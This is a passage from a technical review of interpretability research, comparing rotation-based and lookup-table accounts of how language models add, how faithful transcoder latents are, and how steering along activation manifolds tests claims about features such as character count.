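then for whole numbers the activation is positive only when $x + y = 5$. For 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both readings are 0.5. For 1 + 3 the first is negative, and for 2 + 4 the second is. One gated neuron can therefore do what no transcoder latent can, and a transcoder that replaces it would have to split the work among several latents. In such a model, lookup-table latents could come from the transcoder's design.

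### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the representation of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They fitted the activation for a number $a$ with a line and four circles:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

Here $C$ is a fitted matrix that places these nine coordinates in the residual stream. Position on the circle with period 10 gives the ones digit, and position on the circle with period 100 gives the last two digits. In what they call the "Clock" algorithm, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. This gives a rotation that corresponds to each of the two main paths in Haiku's graph:

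| | Path in the graph | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ones digit | "_6 + _9" activates "ends in 5" | 216° + 324° = 180° after a full turn, which is 5 on the period-10 circle |
| Size | "about 36 plus about 60" activates "near 92" | 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, which is 95 on the period-100 circle |

A table for adding two ones digits has 100 entries, or 55 if order doesn't matter. The rotation replaces them all with one rule, much like the idealized rotation between circles of latents.

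The causal evidence for the helix is good. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum and replaced the activation of the first number with the helix fit for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.2. Copying the whole activation raised it by 8.3, using the nine leading principal components by 6.1, and using a polynomial fit by 3.1. At the final token, MLPs 14 to 18 mostly read the helices for the two numbers and write the helix for their sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer.

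The evidence for rotation is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model starts with two helices and ends with a third, but they could not isolate the computation that produces the third. They suspect that the MLPs use identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models, which they attribute to Llama's gated MLPs. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than principal components, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

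Rotation doesn't explain Haiku's odd answers after suppression either. Negating 6 on the period-10 circle gives the opposite point, 1, and 1 + 9 ends in 0 rather than 8.

### One sum or every sum

In their joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues use addition as their example of how transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. They note that the helix evidence suggests a general rule, but attribution graphs for the same task contain lookup-table latents. A transcoder may therefore match the model on many individual prompts without reflecting the overall arrangement of its representations.

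They also point out that an attribution graph is an "execution trace". It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging the graphs from many prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues had already looked beyond single prompts. They took every latent active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums and examined the direct weights between them, which don't depend on the prompt. Most of these connections made sense. Latents for particular numbers fed lookup-table latents, which fed latents for sums at different levels of precision. Almost no latents represented the complete answer until the last few layers. These results describe addition in general, so the lookup tables aren't a side effect of looking at only one sum. But the weights belong to the transcoder, and if it misrepresents the mechanism on every prompt,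 combining more prompts can't correct the error.

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study Haiku, which may add differently from GPT-J. The disagreement could therefore come from differences between the models as well as between the methods.

### How a transcoder can invent a mechanism

Olah's note describes a small case where a transcoder clearly gets the mechanism wrong. The model being explained takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. The training data are mostly random, but one list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, makes up 5% of the examples. A transcoder trained on these data learns a latent for that list, which is active when all three ones are present and writes all three outputs at once. The model has no mechanism specific to that list, but the transcoder learns one because activating one latent instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty.

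The two mechanisms give the same outputs on the repeated list but differ on nearby inputs. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the model lowers only the first output. If the latent's activation is the sum of the three inputs minus 2, with negative values set to zero, the same change lowers its activation from 1 to 0.9 and reduces all three outputs. Olah therefore added a penalty to the training loss for differences between the two Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. The penalty removed the memorizing latent, but some other latents remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

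A "_6 + _9" latent could arise in the same way. The pair is common in training data, and one latent for the combination incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than separate latents for its parts. Replacing this latent with "_9 + _9" changes the answer to 1998, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The experiment shows that later layers respond to what the latent writes, but it doesn't test whether the model itself has a unit that turns on for a 6 and a 9. A model that added by rotation could also give an answer ending in 8 if the new latent wrote the point for 8 on the model's ones-digit circle.

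Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used for the addition graph, can also skip steps. Consider a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Its first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. When both XORs are true, a faithful dictionary has two active latents in the first layer and one in the second. A cross-layer transcoder needs only one active latent in total, because four combinations of inputs make the whole expression true and it can give each of them a first-layer latent that writes both the XOR results and the final answer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, trained cross-layer transcoders do learn such shortcuts. They reproduce both layers exactly without any second-layer latents, so the graph shows a two-step computation as one step.

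The penalty on decoder length doesn't prevent this. It uses the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors, so one latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers counts as √2, or about 1.4, while two separate latents writing one vector each would count as 2.

Real cross-layer graphs do have shorter paths. On one analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path of 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. Some of that shortening comes from merging repeated steps, as intended. In two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents that write more to later layers tend to be less similar to any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They see this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly merges work shared by several layers might not resemble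 a single neuron either. The addition graph still has several steps, so the transcoder hasn't collapsed addition into one lookup, although it could have skipped steps within a path.

### Heuristics in the model's own neurons

The lookup tables may belong to the model rather than the transcoder. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view without using one. They studied individual MLP neurons in four models. Kantamneni and Tegmark later studied the helix in two of these, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to do arithmetic correctly. Each seemed to follow a simple rule, such as being active when the first number is even or when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules and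 concluded that the model adds with a "bag of heuristics".

Switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 points from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. The matching neurons did give slightly less support to the correct answer when the model was wrong.

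This is strong evidence that the heuristics in the graph aren't just artifacts of the transcoder. It is weaker evidence against rotation, because many of the heuristics are periodic. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

Neurons that look like separate heuristics can also carry out a rotation together. Let $x$ and $y$ be the angles of two digits on the period-10 circle. A neuron with preferred angle $\varphi$ could receive the input

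$$\cos(x-\varphi) + \cos(y-\varphi) = 2\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\,\cos\left(\frac{x+y}{2}-\varphi\right)$$

and be active when this is positive. Suppose many such neurons have preferred angles spaced evenly around the circle, and each writes a vector at angle $2\varphi$. The most active neurons have a preferred angle near half of $x+y$, or directly opposite it. Doubling the angle sends both to the same place, so the combined output points at $x+y$.

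For 6 and 9, the most active neurons are near 270°. Doubling that angle gives 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the digit 5. On its own, the neuron at 270° looks like a heuristic for two digits around 7 or 8. It is active for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and 7 + 7, and it satisfies the parallelogram constraint. The whole ring, however, adds angles. The signal disappears when the digits are five apart, so a model would need another mechanism for those sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that other researchers have found this type of calculation in one-layer transformers.

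Ameisen and colleagues also think the two accounts are largely compatible. They describe their latents as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm, and some of the important ones have plots like those of the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves. But latents for numbers that begin with 9 or 95 don't fit a wave description. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 but not from 50 to 80 wouldn't fit one either, because both ranges fall on the same part of the period-100 circle. Rotation can therefore explain some of the heuristics, but probably not all.

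### The same neurons in both accounts

Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing the accounts in a single model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months on a circle, but it answers by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating the circle six months, as the idealized weekday example might suggest. When they copied the part of the activation that represents the result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

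The addition happens in the MLP at layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that do it for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. That is fewer than the 55 or more that a table with one neuron for each pair of digits would need. The neurons form groups, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The team trained probes on plain addition to read the angles of the sum, then used them to change the angles in the other tasks. The answers moved to match the new sum, but the team had to set the points at ten times their normal distance from the center, which suggests that the circles alone may not control the answer.

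Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for these neurons in three public transcoders. Most of the latents that write to the subspace for the sum closely matched one of the neurons, and only these had strong causal effects. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The latents and neurons also had similar plots over the two numbers. A weaker group wrote to the same subspace without closely matching the neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard it as an artifact of training.

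For Llama, this favors the view that both descriptions are true at different levels. The latents that matter correspond to real units in the model, and groups of those units compute positions on circles. The transcoder also seems to have added some latents that don't correspond to anything the model uses, and a graph could include both kinds.

The match between latents and neurons has limits. A transcoder latent has one encoder direction, so it can only approximate a gated neuron that multiplies two readings. With the matched latents removed, the model still solved almost a third of the problems, so other components contribute. The matched latents also come from per-layer transcoders for Llama, whereas the "_6 + _9" latent comes from a cross-layer transcoder for Haiku. The neurons in Haiku's addition circuit may not form similar groups.

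### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Removing parts of the model itself and checking which sums fail would settle how it adds. If the model stores a separate entry for 6 and 9, removing the neurons for that entry should spoil 36 + 59 but leave 37 + 58 intact, although both equal 95. If it rotates the digits, removing the period-10 plane should cause errors in ones digits generally. If it uses a ring of neurons, the damage should be between these two extremes, because removing the neurons near 270° would affect 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 together.

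Researchers would need to run the same test on the transcoder. If removing "_6 + _9" there impairs addition only for that pair, but no set of neurons in the model has the same selective effect, the table is an artifact of the transcoder. They should also change one number's activation slightly and compare how the MLP and the transcoder respond, as Olah's Jacobian penalty does during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the Jacobians matched poorly in Gemma, so the responses may differ here too, but they didn't measure the match on addition.

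Existing experiments cover parts of this. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons grouped by rule and found selective damage, but most of those rules covered more than a single pair of digits. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed all the matched addition latents together, and that experiment can't distinguish a table from a rotation. Nobody appears to have tried to remove one pair of digits from a model while leaving the other pairs with the same sum intact. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good place to start, since researchers already know which 28 neurons to test.

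## How to test a claim about a whole manifold

Researchers usually test an attribution graph by changing some latents in the real model and checking whether later nodes change as the graph predicts. The result is easy to interpret when a latent represents something that is present to a greater or lesser degree. But when a feature's values lie along a curve, the same change can replace one value with another, or with a point that doesn't correspond to any value.

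### What the usual check can confirm

Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply the activations they test by −1. A cross-layer latent writes to many layers, and if they added the change at each one while the model ran, they could count it twice, because the model's own computation also carries earlier changes forward. So they compute the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed over a range of layers, and let the model run normally from the end of that range. For supernodes, they choose the end layer with the largest effect on the output.

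This method, "constrained patching", also keeps the attention patterns frozen, so some of its results are nearly guaranteed. Suppose latent A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, because the experiment repeats the dot product that gave the edge its weight. Only the effects on C and the word test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they mostly change several latents at once and check only whether later nodes go up or down.

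The factor of −1 is a practical choice. Setting the activations to zero often changes the output too little, probably because the latents capture only part of the mechanism, so the team multiplies the activations by −1 instead.

Frozen attention is a more serious limitation for line breaking, because changing the count then can't change how much Haiku's boundary heads attend to the newline. A test of this step has to let attention vary.

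### Scaling latents on a curve

In the rotation example, ten latents tile a circle, and a point at 18 degrees activates the latents at 0 and 36 degrees equally. Scaling them has these effects:

| Change | Angle of the new point | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18° | 1 |
| Double the latent at 0° | 12° | 1.51 |
| Set the latent at 0° to zero | 36° | 0.53 |
| Negate the latent at 0° | 108° | 0.32 |
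| Negate both latents | 198° | 1 |
| Set both latents to zero | none | 0 |

Every change to a single latent moves the point off the circle. Negating the latent at 0 degrees produces a weak version of a value 90 degrees away. The target latents in the example have a threshold of 0.81, so none would be active, and one latent would appear to have carried the whole feature.

Negating both latents moves the point to the opposite side of the circle. The two target latents in the graph switch off, as the graph predicts, but two others, at 252 and 288 degrees, switch on. Those two aren't in the graph, so a researcher who watches only its nodes would conclude that the feature had been suppressed, when only its value had changed.

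Negating a point on a rippled curve doesn't give a point for another value. For the five-dimensional curve described earlier, the negative of any point has a cosine similarity of at most 0.25 with every point on the curve. Setting the whole group to zero may be reasonable for weekdays, since most text doesn't mention one. It is less reasonable for character counts, because every token has a position in its line, so Haiku doesn't normally process a token without a count.

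Moving activations off the curve may also degrade the model's outputs in general. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering on the assumption that outputs become less valid as activations move away from the manifold, whatever its shape. If that is right, negating a latent could have a large effect because of this general degradation rather than because the feature was lost.

The alternative is to move along the manifold. If $\mathbf{m}(\theta)$ is the point for the current value and $\mathbf{m}(\theta')$ the point for another, the new activation is

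$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m}(\theta) + \mathbf{m}(\theta')$$

The rest of the activation stays the same, and the feature takes a value that ordinary text could produce.

### Changing Haiku's character count

Gurnee and colleagues did this with the aluminum prompt, using average activations as the points on the curve. The true character count at the last word, "called", is 42. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, repeating this for a range of counts. They made the change in three adjacent early layers and at the last two words, giving "also" a count six lower than "called" to keep the two counts consistent.

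The researchers swapped the entire average in one version and only the part within the six-dimensional count subspace in another. Swapping only that part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. This test is more demanding than multiplying by −1 because it checks a prediction for every count. A lower count leaves more space on the line, so the newline should become less likely once "aluminum" fits.

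They ran the same test on the number of characters remaining, which the model computes later. Swapping its average at the last word also changed the newline prediction. To test the link between the two, one could also change the character count and check whether the number of characters remaining shifts by the same amount.

The averages may reflect line width as well as the count, because a count of 120 can occur only in lines at least 120 characters wide. Restricting the swap to six dimensions reduces this problem but may not remove it, since some of the counting latents also depend on width.

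Gurnee and colleagues also removed the count subspace from one early layer and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the count subspace made predictions much worse only when the next token was a newline. Removing the subspace for characters remaining had the same effect.

### Whether the subspace holds other features

Superposition lets unrelated features share directions, so removing a subspace could also remove parts of other features, and the resulting damage might have nothing to do with counting. Gurnee and colleagues accept that researchers shouldn't generally assume a subspace belongs to one feature, but they consider the count subspace a safer case because it is "densely active". Features can share directions with little interference if they are rarely active together. The count is present on nearly every token, so another feature in the same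 six dimensions would almost always interfere with it.

This is a good reason, and the small effect on other predictions supports it. But an average over all other tokens could hide damage to rare features. If a feature matters on one token in 10,000 and losing it raises the loss there by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005. The random subspace is also a weak control, because six random directions in a large residual stream usually contain little of the variation in the activations. A better control would remove six directions with as much variation as the count subspace.

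The argument doesn't extend to weekdays. Most tokens have nothing to do with a day of the week, so other features can use the plane of the weekday circle most of the time. Swapping values is safer than removal there because it adds a fixed vector without erasing whatever else is in the plane.

### Misleading the counting heads

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the prompt instead of editing the activations directly. Gurnee and colleagues studied the heads involved in counting on other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to source code, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to the string "@@". This string marks a place where it can make sense to start counting.

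The team then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The insertion disrupted the newline prediction, and the heads divided their attention between the earlier newline and the "@@". Gurnee and colleagues call this a "visual illusion", by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

To check whether any odd string would do the same, they inserted 180 two-character sequences in the same places, half of which repeated one character. Most had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few disrupted the prediction substantially, mostly ones that look like code or delimiters, such as ">>". Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to change the prediction more.

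The illusion also occurs when the prompt asks Haiku directly which of two lines is shorter. The "@@" can lead Haiku to judge a line as shorter, but if the text after the "@@" is longer than the other line, Haiku picks the other line. This fits the idea that Haiku starts counting again at the "@@".

These results are good evidence for the account of the attention heads, because the team predicted a failure from what the heads do elsewhere and never gave the model an artificial activation. They don't test the shape of the curve, because heads that started counting from the wrong place would cause the same mistake even if the count were stored in some other form.

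### Steering between values

Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B between the average activations for different values of a concept, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The output probabilities changed smoothly on tasks that depend on the concept, such as describing a temperature in words. They argue that steering with single latents is often unreliable because it pushes activations off the manifold. But a smooth change between neighboring values is weak evidence that the manifold is curved, since a straight line between two nearby points on a curve is almost the same as the curve, and blending two separate states could also change the output smoothly.

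Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared curved and straight paths over longer distances in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave the same Llama model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points in turn along a path between two answers, following either the curve or a straight line.

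Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbors, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". On this line, unrelated words also sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, two-thirds of the path around it from Monday to Thursday is closest in angle to Tuesday or Wednesday. Only 29% of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is, and all of that part lies less than 0.36 of the radius from the center, where the day is weakly represented.

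To measure how natural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities for each answer. The score for a steering path is its average distance from that curve, so lower is better:

| Task | Path along the curve | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

This comparison favors the curved path because the curve passes close to the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which should produce those answers anyway. Only the points between the averages really test the claim, and the "natural" outputs at those points are also interpolated. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that Llama's weekdays are seven separate states.

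The reverse experiment is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. The resulting activations were still closer to the activation curve than the straight line was. For weekdays, their fit to the curve had an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the match was only partial, with values of 0.47 and 0.24.

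They also tested a two-dimensional surface. The model read a long random walk over words that they had assigned to a five-by-five grid, and its activations came to reflect the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted row and hardly affected the column, and moving along the other did the opposite. A group node for a feature with two coordinates would need this kind of independent control.

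Other work supports the same conclusion. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering along a fitted curve kept a model's predicted distribution closer to the target than steering in a straight line. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder to learn the activation manifold without labels, which would help when nobody knows the variable in advance. But it still scores the results against a curve through the average outputs for known answers.

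For attribution graphs, the main limitation of Wurgaft and colleagues' study is that they steer the answer itself, at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, and leave intermediate quantities to future work. The character count in the line-breaking experiments is an intermediate quantity, so those experiments are better evidence about nodes in the middle of a graph.

Steering along a whole curve can also hide which of its directions the model uses. Hindupur and colleagues could control which of two numbers Qwen chose as larger by copying the activation along one direction. When they copied activations from a prompt comparing 60 with 10 into one comparing 3 with 10, Qwen answered 3. This changed which position Qwen chose, but not the number in that position. They claim only that the direction is sufficient, since Qwen may have other ways to reach the answer.

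### Telling curved features from straight ones

Scaling a latent is a fair test when the feature is a ray from the origin, because the scaled point stays on the ray. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) propose a way to identify such latents in advance. The tangent space at an activation contains the directions in which the activation can move a very short distance without leaving the manifold. An activation vector on a ray from the origin lies in its tangent space, while one on a circle centered at the origin is perpendicular to it. Projecting activations onto their tangent spaces should therefore keep the straight features and remove the circular ones. Projecting onto the normal space, which contains the perpendicular directions, should do the reverse.

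They tested this on a small network trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight mostly zero values. The network used two circles to do the addition. The tangent projection preserved the list almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance, while the normal projection preserved addition and ruined the list. They also trained an SAE with 28 latents on the network. Of these, 22 tiled the circles and six represented the list. The share of each latent that lay in the normal space separated the two groups almost perfectly, so a researcher could use this share to decide which latents to group before drawing a graph.

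The method may not work as well on language models because it depends on the circle having a fixed radius. If a feature also varies in intensity, as weekdays do in GPT-2, the point can move toward or away from the origin without leaving the manifold. The radial direction then belongs to the tangent space, and the method would classify the circle as straight. Results on larger models were mixed. On a test of intermediate steps in arithmetic, keeping only the normal part improved the readout for OLMo 2, but keeping only one part, normal or tangent, made it worse for Llama 3.2. For Qwen 2.5, the tangent part alone did at least as well as the full activation on every test.

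Mackey and colleagues also prove a theorem about the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation promotes. The lens uses the average derivative of the final layer with respect to an earlier one. Natural activations don't fully determine this derivative, because it also includes the model's response to changes that move an activation off the manifold. Their theorem is that a smooth function can match the model on every natural activation and still have a very different average derivative. In Llama 3.2, they trained a small adapter that changed the lens's readout for a sentence while leaving the model's output almost the same.

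The theorem doesn't directly apply to the edges of a transcoder graph, because each edge is computed for one prompt, along fixed linear paths between transcoder latents rather than by differentiating through the model's MLPs. But there is a similar risk, because training fits a transcoder only to activations that occur, so it may not respond like the model to a point off the manifold. If negating a latent creates such a point, the graph could still be right about ordinary text even if it mispredicts the model's response.

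### What a group node would have to predict

Suppose a researcher replaces Haiku's ten counting latents with one group node. To test the node, they could set the ten activations to their usual values for another count and leave everything else unchanged. This should change the newline prediction about as much as swapping the average within the six-dimensional subspace. A much smaller effect would mean the group is missing some of the latents that represent the count.

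The next node should also move to the right place, not just become more or less active. In the rotation example, moving the source from 18 to 60 degrees should move the target from 90 to 132 degrees and leave its distance from the center unchanged. For the character count, the researcher would let the attention patterns change and check whether the boundary heads attend to the newline as the matrix between count and width predicts. The same matrix should work for lines of 50 and 100 characters.

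Other features should stay the same. For example, changing the count in the aluminum prompt should affect the newline, but the "say aluminum" latent should keep roughly its original value before the two paths meet. The researcher should also swap each dimension of the node separately, because a dimension that never affects anything later doesn't belong in the explanation.

A graph of single latents may pass many of these tests if the changes are small enough that the same latents stay active. Larger changes would show whether the group node is an improvement. For example, moving the count from 42 to 100 activates latents that aren't in the original graph, so only the group node makes a prediction.

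## Whether the geometric account holds in other models and tasks

A group node takes work to build and test, so it is worth having only if many computations use curves like the one that represents character count in Haiku. Outside researchers can't repeat the line-breaking study on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. They have looked for the same curve in open models instead, and for similar curves in other tasks.

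### The character count in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested five model families. Gemma-2 models predicted 71% to 78% of the newlines, while GPT-2 models predicted at most 20%. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Pythia-410m got 64% right and the much larger GPT-2-XL got 20%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that differences in training data explain it.

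They then trained linear probes for the count at every layer and averaged the activations for each count:

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variance of the averages in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

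Where the probes work well, the averages follow a smooth curve, often a helix. Public SAEs for Llama and Gemma-2-9B contain latents with hill-shaped response curves, and the peaks cover almost the whole line. These latents' decoders span a space that contains nearly all of the curve. Automatically written descriptions often missed that the latents track position.

The open models' best probes for the character count come from later layers than in Haiku, where the count is already clear in the first two layers. Three dimensions are usually enough to capture the count's curve in the open models, compared with six in Haiku. The data may partly explain these differences, because neither the probes nor the averages can distinguish the count from the number of characters remaining. Every line had the same maximum width, so the number remaining was always about 150 minus the count. Haiku computes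 the number remaining later than the count and represents it on a simpler curve.

This evidence is only correlational, but Todd and colleagues also ran interventions on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main directions of the count curve at layer 5 sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width they tested, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. Copying the cleaner helix from their fine-tuned model into the original lowered the average error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, compared with 7.3 for the fine-tuned model itself. Llama's line breaking therefore seems to depend on the helix but also on something else, which a group node containing only the helix would probably leave out.

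### One set of heads for many kinds of length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, began by asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a fixed length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from the token "-word". One writes most strongly early in the sentence, another in the middle, and the third just before the end, much like Haiku's sets of boundary heads.

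The model can also infer an unstated length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it random strings of equal length between backticks, then replaced the activations at the closing backticks with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the next string would end at roughly the shorter length. In the heads' key space, the activations at the closing backticks lie on a curve ordered by string length, and the queries lie on a similar curve ordered by current position. For two of the three heads, the curves match best where position equals length, and the similarities show the same ringing as in Haiku.

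Dunefsky and colleagues used the heads' outputs as a probe on ordinary text, and the probe responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, hashes and cells in text tables. A single group node for "length remaining" might therefore work in graphs of all these prompts, whereas separate supernodes would probably get separate names. Their study is the strongest evidence that the line-breaking geometry extends beyond one task and one model, though two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study. Their interventions replaced whole activations, so they didn't test positions on the curve, and they didn't intervene on the tweets or tables.

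### Four other ordered quantities

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the same geometry in quantities less related to length. They studied bracket depth, Python indentation, table row and column, and the size of numbers in web text, using Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each quantity, they averaged the residual stream at each value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance.

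To measure "twist", they applied each attention head's query matrix to these averages and compared the distances between them before and after:

$$\text{twist} = 1 - \text{corr}\left(\mathbf{d}_{\text{resid}},\ \mathbf{d}_{Q}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_{\text{resid}}$ lists the distance between every pair of averages in the residual stream, and $\mathbf{d}_{Q}$ lists the same distances after multiplication by the query matrix. A score of 0 means the head preserved the relative distances.

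| Quantity | Best probe on new text | Components for 90% of variance | Highest twist, Gemma 2B and 9B | Highest twist, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% correct | 1 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Table column | 98–99.6% correct | 1 | – | – |
| Indentation | 94–95% correct | 2–3 | 0.21, 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 75–82% correct | 1–4 | 0.22, 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Size of a number | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0.21, 0.29 | 0.72 |

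Bassi and Tomar conclude that a clean one-dimensional manifold appears when the model can work out the quantity from the current token. They think this is the case for bracket depth and table column. Quantities that combine information from several positions need more dimensions. For the size of numbers, Bassi and Tomar found no coherent manifold.

The bracket result is weaker than it looks. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 lies apart from the averages for depths 2 to 10, which are nearly identical. If ten points coincide and one lies elsewhere, a single component explains all of the variance even though the ten points have no order. The explanation is also doubtful, because a closing bracket looks the same at depth 2 and depth 9. Table columns are a better case because probes identify the column almost perfectly, but finding the column also requires counting the separators before it.

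Their measure of dimension is a bigger problem because it counts principal components, which gives the embedding dimension. A quantity that needs only one component therefore lies close to a straight line. Haiku's character count is a single quantity, but it lies on a curve that needs several components, so this measure would put it in the higher-dimensional group. The results for indentation and numbers are thus compatible with curves like those found in Haiku.

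The evidence from sparse dictionaries is also inconclusive. Of the 20 latents that varied most with bracket depth in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 15 were selective for particular depths. For the size of numbers, up to 12 of 20 were selective, but none rose or fell steadily. Bassi and Tomar treat the lack of a steady rise or fall as evidence against an orderly representation, but the latents that tile Haiku's count also rise and then fall. Bassi and Tomar also describe the response curves for numbers as erratic, which is a better reason for doubt.

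### Building a curve or only reading it

Bassi and Tomar distinguish heads that build a manifold from heads that only read one. For bracket depth, the averages already lie mostly along one direction in the earliest layers, and no head twists them much, so they think the heads only need to read the manifold. For indentation and table rows, the share of variance in the first component starts lower and rises through the network, which they take as a sign that heads are building the manifold.

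The twist score can't establish this distinction, because a query matrix affects where a head attends, not what it writes. The rising share of variance is more relevant to building, but MLPs could cause it too. The twist score also measures something different from the twist in Haiku, which slides a curve along itself without changing any distance between its points. A query matrix that did exactly that would have a twist score of 0.

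Bassi and Tomar report that twisting is 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen than in the Gemma models, but the maximum scores in their results give ratios of only 2.4 to 3.8 for indentation and numbers. The models hardly differ for table rows. Bassi and Tomar distinguish useful twisting from distortion by checking whether a head keeps the values in order along its first component. Qwen's strongest indentation heads keep this order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77, while its number heads reach at most 0.23.

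With only six levels of indentation, about one random ordering in ten would score 0.77 or higher in either direction. Several heads above that level are better evidence than one, but they aren't independent, because they read related averages. The low score for numbers is also ambiguous, because a head that arranged values in order around a circle could score close to 0 too, depending on the direction of the first component.

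Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced each activation's component in the three main directions with that of a token with a different value. This lowered probe accuracy by 49 to 67 percentage points for indentation and by 65 to 83 for table columns, while the same replacement in random directions usually changed it by less than one point. The result was less clear for numbers in Qwen, where replacement in random directions also lowered accuracy considerably. These experiments show that the information is concentrated in a few directions but not that the model uses it, as Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, because they measured only the probe's accuracy and not the model's output.

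### A quantity that no token states

Brackets and line lengths can be counted from the text, but *The Shape of Beliefs* examines a quantity the model has to estimate. Llama-3.2-1B reads a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are not stated in the prompt. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number closely match that distribution.

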